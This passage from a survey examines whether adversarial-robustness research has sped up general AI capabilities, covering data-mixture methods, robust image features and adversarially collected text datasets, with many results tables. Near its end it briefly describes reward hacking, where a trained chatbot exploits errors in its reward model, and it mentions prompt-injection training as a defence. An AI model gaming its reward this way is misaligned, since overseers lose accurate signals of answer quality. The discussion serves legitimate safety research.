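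Work on ordinary accuracy also influenced work on robustness. TRADES makes models robust with nearly the same penalty that Miyato and colleagues had used to learn from unlabelled data.

For text, researchers make small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, because they can't change a word slightly as they can a pixel. FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2019, makes several such changes while adapting a trained language model to a particular task, and trains on all of them. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it raised BERT-base's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the stronger RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Each additional change requires more computation, since it needs another pass through the model and back.

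Jiang and colleagues published a similar method, SMART, in the same year. It penalises answers that change when the embeddings do, and limits how far each update can move the model. Four of them then built DeBERTa at Microsoft and used a related method to adapt its largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In early 2021 that version became the first single model to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. DeBERTa also had a new network design, so the result can't be credited to the adversarial step alone.

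In these results, "virtual" attacks on text improved scores, and developers of a leading model thought them worth using. This qualifies Hendrycks and Woodside's view that such attacks bring no marked improvement. But the gains were small, and the methods suit models adapted to one narrow task at a time, which is no longer the main way to build language systems.

### From protecting a rare group to choosing training data

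Researchers have also applied min-max optimization to groups of examples. A classifier with high average accuracy can fail on a small group because it has learned a shortcut. For example, if most pictures of waterbirds show water, the classifier may rely on the background and misclassify a duck on land.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tackled this problem with a method called Group DRO, for "distributionally robust optimisation". They divided the training data into groups and minimised the average loss in whichever group was doing worst:

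$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. No attacker changes the examples, and the worst case is the worst group average.

Group DRO mostly failed at first. A large network can memorise all its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no group with a high loss to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights. The table compares ordinary training, run to completion, with Group DRO stopped early.

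| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling waterbirds from land birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Telling blond from dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points. With the penalty instead of early stopping, average accuracy on the bird task fell by only 0.7 points. A developer interested only in average accuracy would still have had no reason to use the method.

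In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Stanford nevertheless found a use for it. This Xie is Sang Michael Xie, not the Cihang Xie who worked on AdvProp. The team wanted to decide how much of each kind of text, such as web pages, code or scientific papers, a language model should learn from. Developers had mostly set these proportions by intuition or by training many models on different mixtures.

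DoReMi works in three stages. A developer first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way. The developer then trains a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO, treating each source of text as a group. For each source $i$, the method compares the proxy's average loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ with the reference model's loss $\ell_i^{\text{ref}}$ and puts more weight $\alpha_i$ on the sources where the proxy is furthest behind:

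$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i\alpha_i\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Finally, the developer discards both small models and trains a large one in the ordinary way, mixing the text in proportion to the average weights from the second stage.

At each step, the method multiplies each source's weight by the exponential of its shortfall, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose code and web text each have a weight of 0.5, and the proxy's shortfall is 0.4 on code and 0.1 on web text. The new weights are then about 0.57 and 0.43. Comparing the proxy with a reference model matters because some text, such as lists of random numbers, is hard for any model to predict, and a method that favoured the highest loss would waste training on it.

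Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion. They tested this method on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and language tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's standard proportions. It reached the standard model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model, so reaching that accuracy still took less than half the computation overall.

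The robust model itself often performed poorly. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters, it predicted text worse than an ordinary baseline model of the same size on all 22 sources. An ordinary model trained on the data mixture obtained from this proxy beat that baseline on 19. Anyone who judged Group DRO only by the models it produced would have missed the value of the mixture and concluded that the method had nothing to offer capabilities research.

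### Later tests of DoReMi

DoReMi's advantage has been less consistent in other researchers' tests. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. They compared several methods for choosing the mixture against simply giving every source an equal share. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

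| Text sources | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| GitHub code, cleaned web text | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| Scientific papers, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| Web text, GitHub code, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi beat equal shares in three of the six cases, by small margins, and lost badly in two. None of the other published methods beat equal shares in every case either. Chen and colleagues attribute part of DoReMi's trouble to its update rule, which ignores the possibility that training on one source makes a model better at predicting another, as Stack Exchange might for code. These models were tiny, though, and DoReMi might do better at the scale it was designed for.

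*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the published DoReMi weights on models with 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy across 14 tests was 45.1% with the Pile's standard proportions and 46.8% with DoReMi's. Training only on the Pile's general web text also gave 46.8%. DoReMi had raised the share of that text from 11% to 61%, so much of its benefit may have come from correcting a shortage of web text in the standard mixture. The comparison is slightly unfair to DoReMi because five of the Pile's 22 sources were no longer available, so Liu and colleagues had to rescale DoReMi's weights.

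Their own method, RegMix, reached 47.3% and used about a tenth as much computing as DoReMi to choose its mixture. RegMix has no worst-case element. It trains hundreds of very small models on random mixtures, fits a statistical model that predicts performance from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance.

### Are developers using these methods in 2026?

The best public evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and methods. The institute chose the data mixture by training many small models on different mixtures, following RegMix and two similar methods (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. It notes that DoReMi has worked in some settings, but cites the weaknesses that *Aioli* found in update rules like DoReMi's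 and calls training many small models simpler to implement.

Developers still need to choose mixtures, and gain a lot by choosing well. In tests with 64 kinds of text, a model trained on Chen and colleagues' best mixture needed about a third as many steps to reach the same performance as one trained on every source in proportion to its size. DoReMi helped to show that small models could guide this choice for much larger ones, but this developer, at least, has replaced it with a method that lacks its worst-case element.

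The makers of the strongest closed models, including Google, don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use DoReMi. Xie and colleagues thank members of the team behind Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for discussions, but this doesn't show that Bard used DoReMi. The clearest case of adversarial training at a leading company is OpenAI's use of prompt injection attacks in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI did this to make the model resist attacks, which is the original purpose of adversarial training.

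Researchers have also used group DRO in work on reasoning. Many developers train reasoning models by having them attempt each problem several times and rewarding the correct attempts. The usual methods give every problem the same weight and number of attempts, so they waste effort on problems the model can already solve.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent used Group DRO to redirect training effort. They sorted about 14,000 mathematics problems into groups by how often the model had recently solved them, and kept updating the groups as it improved. One version of their method gives more weight to the groups where the model does worst. The other has the model make more attempts at the problems it can learn most from, without increasing the average number of attempts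 per problem.

They tested both on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. Compared with a standard method, the two versions raised the share of solved problems by an average of 10.6% and 10.1%. These are relative gains, so a model that had solved 50% of the problems would solve about 55%. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and there is no public evidence that a leading company trains its models this way. But mathematical reasoning is a general capability, so this gain is a clearer case of technical spillover than AdvProp's extra point in image recognition.

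### Who reused the methods, and how soon

The time between the robustness work and its reuse has ranged from a few months to six years.

| Reuse | Robustness work behind it | Time between them | Who reused it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training (2015) | Early adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) | Less than a year | [Miyato and colleagues], to learn from unlabelled data |
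| AdvProp (2019) | Attacks and training of Mądry and colleagues (2017) | About two years | Google and Johns Hopkins, for more accurate image recognition |
| FreeLB (2019) | A cheaper form of adversarial training (2019) | A few months | University of Maryland and Microsoft, for better language scores |
| DoReMi (2023) | Group DRO (2019) | Three and a half years | Google DeepMind and Stanford, for cheaper training of language models |
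| Reasoning with Group DRO (2026) | Group DRO (2019) | About six years | Tencent, for better mathematical reasoning |

In several cases the same people worked on both robustness and capabilities, so methods could be reused without a capabilities researcher first having to come across the robustness literature. Cihang Xie published a defence against adversarial attacks in the same year as AdvProp. Tom Goldstein helped to develop both FreeLB and the less compute-intensive form of adversarial training it drew on, and Percy Liang worked on both Group DRO and DoReMi. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a great deal of AI safety research, supported Xie with a gift while he worked on Fast AdvProp.

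It is harder to know how much these projects sped up AI development, because other researchers were already close to some of the same ideas. Panaganti and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have trained models to concentrate on hard examples since at least the 1990s, when they developed boosting, which gives more weight to the examples a model last got wrong. Someone might well have built a similar method for reasoning models even if Group DRO had never existed.

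## Are the features of robust models useful for other tasks?

The features of robust models help a network recognise new kinds of images, mainly when those images are small or labelled examples are scarce. They also let a classifier generate recognisable pictures. Neither use has become common, because developers have found methods that work better.

AdvProp's users discard the settings that make a network resist attack, but the researchers discussed in this section keep the robust network and reuse what it has learned.

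### Why robust features may look more human

In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker could reverse the weak clues but not the strong one, so a robust classifier had to rely on the strong one. With real images, adversarial training likewise favours features that differ between categories by much more than the attacker can change them. The attacker's changes are too small for people to see, so the features that remain are more likely to be visible to people.

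*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness as a "prior", a preference about features that the designer builds into training. Designers had already used other priors, for example by building networks that respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too resembles human vision in one more way.

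They tested this by taking two unrelated photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and searching for a change to the first that would give it the same features as the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $R(x)$ is the network's list of features for an image. With an ordinary network, the search could match the second photograph's features without much changing how the first photograph looked, so two unrelated pictures could have almost the same features. With a robust network, the features came close to matching only after the first photograph had changed so much that it resembled the second. The same was true for kinds of object that the network had never seen in training.

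A robust feature can still be the wrong one to use. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a robust network to tell horses from zebras, and one version seemed to associate horses with blue sky. An attacker can't add or remove a blue sky with tiny changes, so adversarial training doesn't discourage this shortcut.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

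A classifier's gradient for an image shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score for a category. One can use it to raise a photograph's "dog" score by repeatedly changing every pixel a little in the direction that increases the score. With an ordinary classifier, this adds what looks like faint noise, but with a robust classifier it adds things a person would recognise as parts of a dog. Researchers say such a robust classifier has perceptually aligned gradients.

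*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) gives one reason for the difference. A mathematical result shows that someone could alter an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without changing its accuracy or training loss, so ordinary training does little to make them meaningful. Adversarial training uses the gradients to construct its attacks, so they affect the loss.

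Aligned gradients also appear with defences other than adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* and found that classifiers trained directly to have aligned gradients became more robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients look meaningful at intermediate levels of robustness, but that networks trained to be excessively robust lose both accuracy and gradient alignment.

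### Transfer to new kinds of images

Developers often train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a task with less data, which is called transfer learning. They can freeze the network and train only a new final layer, or continue training the whole network, which takes more compute and usually works better.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches with 12 image datasets. They trained each of four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet once in the ordinary way and up to nine times against attacks with limits from $\epsilon=0.01$ to $\epsilon=5$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest total change allowed to an image. A change of 3, spread evenly over a photograph, moves each pixel value by about two brightness steps out of 255. The table compares the best ordinary network with the best robust one for each dataset.

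| Dataset | Frozen: ordinary | Frozen: robust | Whole network: ordinary | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
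| Birds | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

With frozen networks, the average gain was about 5 percentage points, but the two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of it. When the researchers retrained the whole network, as a developer who wanted the best accuracy usually would, the average gain was only about 0.8 points.

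Much of the gain from frozen features on the other ten datasets comes from the widest of the four networks. ResNet-50, a medium-sized network, gained less than one point on six of the ten, even with the best attack strength for each. Robustness may not be the cause of the widest network's gain, and some other difference between its standard and robust versions seems more likely. Training it against the weakest attack, $\epsilon=0.01$, raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on food. But that attack, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step, and training against it raised the other three networks' CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

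Strong attacks during training often made transfer worse. The table shows this for ResNet-50 with its features frozen.

| Dataset | Ordinary | $\epsilon=0.5$ | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=3$ | $\epsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
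| Pets | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

The best attack strength was 1 or more for the CIFAR datasets but usually about a tenth of that for the other datasets. A developer who reuses robust features to improve accuracy would therefore often choose a network with little resistance to attack.

Salman and colleagues also used robust networks as the starting point for systems that locate and outline objects in pictures. The best robust starting point beat the ordinary one in every test, though on one test an older ordinary network did slightly better than all of them.

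Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of labelled images available for the new task. They used ResNet-50 networks trained either normally or under one of three attack settings, which allowed a total change of up to 3, or a change of up to 4 or 8 brightness steps per pixel. They then retrained the last few layers on six datasets of small images. The table shows how many percentage points the network trained with the total-change limit of 3 gained over the ordinary one.

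| Dataset | 400 images | 3,200 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | +24.7 | +11.2 | +0.7 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | +19.2 | +8.3 | +0.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | +6.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | +4.8 | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | +3.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.2 | +5.5 | +0.8 |

The gains are largest where labels are scarce and the new images look least like ImageNet's photographs. When all the training images are used, the differences are tiny and each comes from a single run. A network trained from scratch on all the house numbers or characters did better than the robust network. Training with the strongest attack setting also hurt transfer in some cases. On CIFAR-100 with all 50,000 images, for example, it left accuracy 2.4 points below the ordinary network's.

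Utrera and colleagues tested whether attacks, which search for damaging inputs, helped more than random noise. Noise helped somewhat, but attacks helped significantly more, and a one-step attack was nearly as good as a 20-step one.

### How a less accurate network can transfer better

Utrera and colleagues' robust network scored 57.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. Earlier research had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transferred better, so the robust network should have transferred badly.

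Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy. They trained six network designs against the same strong attack. The networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy. The most accurate robust network scored 66.1% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary version of the same design scored 77.4% and 97.8%. On pets, the robust version scored 91.9% and the ordinary version 94.6%, so the benefit of robustness does not always outweigh the lost accuracy.

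Some fragile features may also help only on the dataset the network was trained on. A faint texture that happens to go with one ImageNet category raises accuracy on ImageNet, but it may not help a network read house numbers. Utrera and colleagues found that robust networks rely more on shapes and less on textures than ordinary networks do. When they gave ImageNet's photographs the textures of paintings, the robust network classified 20.1% correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%.

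Image size seems to matter a great deal. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for an ImageNet network doesn't restore the fine detail that ordinary features depend on. Salman and colleagues shrank the images in the other datasets to the same size and enlarged them again. On the blurred pet images, frozen ResNet-50 features gave 54.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 70.2% after training with $\epsilon=1$. On the sharp originals, the ordinary features were three points better than the robust ones. Much of the gain from robust features may therefore come from working better when detail is missing, which helps less when a developer has good photographs.

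### Drawing with a robust classifier

Because a robust classifier's gradients point towards recognisable features, it can also generate images. Santurkar and colleagues start from a blurry pattern $x_0$, drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the real images in a category $y$. They then change it to make the classifier more confident of that category:

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)$$

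Drawing an image with the classifier is an attack aimed at a chosen label, with a much larger limit on changes than in training. The ImageNet classifier was trained against changes of up to 3, while drawing allowed changes of up to 40. The same classifier could fill in missing parts of a photograph, sharpen small images and turn sketches into pictures, though it classified only 45% of images correctly.

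They compared its pictures with those of BigGAN, the leading dedicated generator at the time, using two scores. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels each picture with high confidence and the pictures cover many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN |
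|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 259.0 | 233.1 |
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| FID, ImageNet | 36.0 | 7.4 |

The higher ImageNet score is misleading. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers, so the classifier behind the Inception Score is likely to give them confident answers. FID is harder to improve this way, and BigGAN's FID was far better. The image sizes also differ, since *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reported the FID of 7.4 for smaller pictures, on which BigGAN's Inception Score was 166.5.

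Robust classifiers did better as assistants to a dedicated generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To get a picture of category $y$, a developer can add a classifier's gradient at each step:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and makes the half-finished picture $x_t$ more realistic. The second comes from the classifier and makes the picture look more like the category. Kawar and colleagues trained a robust classifier on noisy pictures to supply this second term and compared it with an ordinary classifier on ImageNet.

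Without a classifier, the diffusion model had an FID of 5.91. The ordinary classifier improved this to 2.97 and the robust one to 2.85, so the ordinary classifier achieved about 96% of the robust one's improvement. The robust one also slightly reduced the variety of the pictures. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's picture 40% of the time and the ordinary one's 32%, and had no preference the rest of the time.

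This improves image generation, but Ho and Salimans had already introduced an alternative, classifier-free guidance, in 2021. It combines the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the label, so it needs no separate classifier. Stable Diffusion and other widely used image generators adopted it, which left little demand for a better classifier.

### Do robust features compete with mainstream methods?

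Later researchers kept looking for uses in image generation. *CLIPAG* (2023) gave perceptually aligned gradients to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Simply replacing the original CLIP with this version made the pictures from several text-to-image tools more attractive and closer to their captions. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training to build a single network that classifies robustly and generates images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) has a similar aim and reports good robustness with nearly the accuracy and image quality of earlier combined models. Its tests used CIFAR and parts of ImageNet, and matching other combined models is much easier than matching the leading image generators.

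The main competitors to robust networks for transfer are networks trained on unlabelled images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists results for several of these with frozen features. Of these, DINO scored 60.3% on aircraft, 65.6% on cars and 78.4% on food, well above Salman and colleagues' best robust networks, which scored 44.2%, 51.4% and 69.3%. The robust networks were ahead on CIFAR-100, with 81.2% against 76.7%. The two papers' set-ups differ enough to affect the scores. An ordinary network trained with labels reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 tests, ten points more than in Salman and colleagues' experiments, so part of their large CIFAR gain may reflect a weak baseline.

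Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to process the images, so a robust CLIP that was also more accurate on ordinary images would be valuable to developers. Most robust versions are less accurate on ordinary images than the original. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the original CLIP averaged 62.0% on ordinary images from 14 datasets, and FARE, a robust version, averaged 59.5%. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports 49% to 56% for earlier robust versions on its own tests, and 64% to 67% for a new method that preserves more of CLIP's accuracy. On matching photographs with captions, one variant of that method scored 83.6%, compared with 78.3% for FARE and 86.0% for the original.

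*Double Visual Defense* (2025) is the best evidence that robust training could compete with ordinary training. It used adversarial training while first building a CLIP-style model, whereas most earlier work had adapted a finished one. On ordinary images, the model matched or beat both OpenAI's CLIP and an open copy of it. This suggests that, with enough varied data, a developer might get robustness without giving up much ordinary performance. It doesn't show that the attacks improved the model, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its training with attacks added.

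Robust features have therefore been shown to help with other tasks, but few developers have adopted them. The main exceptions are specialised uses. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find meaningful changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision, which helps explain that decision. Many of the people who demonstrated the benefits were robustness researchers, including several who had worked with Mądry on adversarial training.

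Some recent work goes in the opposite direction, improving robustness with models that others built to generate better pictures. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that features from ordinary image generators give classifiers some resistance to attack with little extra computation, though less resistance than adversarial training does. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses such features to make adversarial training more effective.

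## Does training on adversarially collected examples improve models in general?

Training on examples that people wrote to fool a model makes later models better at similar examples and at the skills those examples require. It has rarely raised scores on ordinary inputs, and in a large randomised study it often lowered them. In recent work on chatbots, adversarial training has greatly improved safety, but general gains have been small or uncertain.

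Several experiments bear on Hendrycks and Woodside's impression that adversarial text written by people improves general capabilities.

### How people wrote ANLI

In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by paying crowd workers to write statements that a current model would misjudge.

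Each worker received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would choose a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model chose the wrong answer, two other people checked the target answer, and a third settled disagreements.

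One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field, and the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the story, but the model classified it as neither implied nor ruled out.

Collection ran for three rounds, each against a stronger model that had also trained on data from any earlier rounds. The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in the first round to about 9% in the third. The training set has about 163,000 examples, including many that the model judged correctly.

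### What training on ANLI changed

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on three existing inference datasets, with and without ANLI. SNLI and MNLI are the standard tests, and the last five rows are "stress tests" that each target one known weakness.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| SNLI | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
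| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |

Nie and colleagues reported record scores on SNLI and MNLI, but ANLI contributed little to them. Their RoBERTa scored 91.0% on MNLI, compared with 90.2% in the original RoBERTa paper, but it scored 90.8% when they trained it on SNLI and MNLI alone. BERT, an older model, scored about a point lower on MNLI when they added ANLI to its training data.

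The 18-point gain in numerical reasoning is real and fits the examples workers wrote. In samples of 500 examples per round, 38% from the first round and 32% from the second required reasoning about quantities, dates or ages. Workers had found that the model was bad at this kind of reasoning, and training on their examples improved it.

When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with the same amount of ANLI data, accuracy on the two standard tests changed by no more than 0.1 points. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score higher on ANLI, but training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's ANLI score by 21 points and left its scores on ordinary inference tests almost unchanged.

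### Twenty rounds instead of three

Three rounds may be too few to cover a model's weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They could run that many because they used only ten passages from old books.

Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 statements about these passages. The first group worked without a model, the second tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test used nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written without interacting with a model, so its design did not favour adversarial data.

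The ordinary statements produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the statements aimed at the changing model did. The model trained on those reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies the ordinary statements gave about 79% accuracy. People scored 93.2%.

Most of the improvement came from having more examples about these passages. Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer model, ALBERT, which started at 69.1%. Training on ordinary statements raised it to 83.1%, and training on adversarial ones raised it to 85.8%, so adversarial collection added 2.7 points to the 14-point gain from ordinary statements. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still thought adversarial examples were better value because the benefit of ordinary ones had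 levelled off.

The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and they offered fewer shortcuts. A model given the statement without the passage answered correctly 75% of the time for ordinary statements and 70% for adversarial ones.

The gain did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two other inference tests, one of them part of MNLI, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from.

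### When adversarial questions made a model worse

The most careful comparison is *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). It randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. One group was offered a bonus for fooling BERT, another was offered a bonus for fooling a model called ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Because assignment was random, differences between the sets of questions must come from the task and not from who chose to do it.

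The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The middle column uses a random selection of questions from workers who were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The questions in the first row come from *Beat the AI* (2020), which accepted only questions that a model answered wrongly.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on questions meant to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
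|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled an earlier BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Numerical reasoning (DROP) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| School exams (RACE) | 28.2% | 31.6% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| News (NewsQA) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Trivia with web search results (SearchQA) | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

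Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions and on questions involving numbers, but mostly hurt results elsewhere. The harm was greater for BERT itself, which did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the harm, but RoBERTa still did better on nine of the 12 datasets when ordinary questions were added instead, usually by less than three points.

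The workers seem to have learned which kinds of questions BERT could answer and avoided them. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 368 of the ordinary questions began with "who" or "when", compared with 209 of the adversarial ones, which had fooled BERT. The adversarial questions were more often about numbers. A model trained on them therefore got more practice with quantities and less with people and dates.

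In every row of the table, the questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than a random selection of questions from the same workers. Nie and colleagues found the reverse for ANLI, where examples that had fooled the model were much more useful for training than the rest, perhaps because people had checked only those.

### Why a written example can teach more than a computed one

A network trained on computed attacks on photographs mostly learns which changes to ignore. By contrast, to judge the statement about the goose, a model has to connect chanting a name with believing that one knows it.

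Nie and colleagues labeled the ANLI examples by what they required. On average, 58% needed outside knowledge or additional facts, 27% needed reasoning about numbers, and 22% depended on word meanings, such as synonyms and antonyms. Understanding ordinary text requires all of these too. Wallace and colleagues point out that automated attacks on text tend to be narrower, because each method focuses on one thing, such as paraphrase or word order.

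This explains why the gains were so uneven. Written examples helped with kinds of reasoning that the ordinary training data didn't cover well enough, such as reasoning about numbers, and added almost nothing elsewhere. The gains may be smaller for today's models, which are trained on far more text than RoBERTa was, probably including most of these kinds of reasoning. Written examples could still help wherever current models have gaps.

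### Training the models that score answers

Developers now train chatbots largely by reinforcement learning, often with a reward model that scores each answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any bad answers that the reward model overrates, so it works like an attack on the reward model. Exploiting the reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking, and beyond some point it makes the answers worse while their scores keep rising.

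The AI safety paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training AI agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, so that people could review the failures and add them to its training data.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a version that needs no human review. They worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their attacker is a language model that learns to write answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, with this reward:

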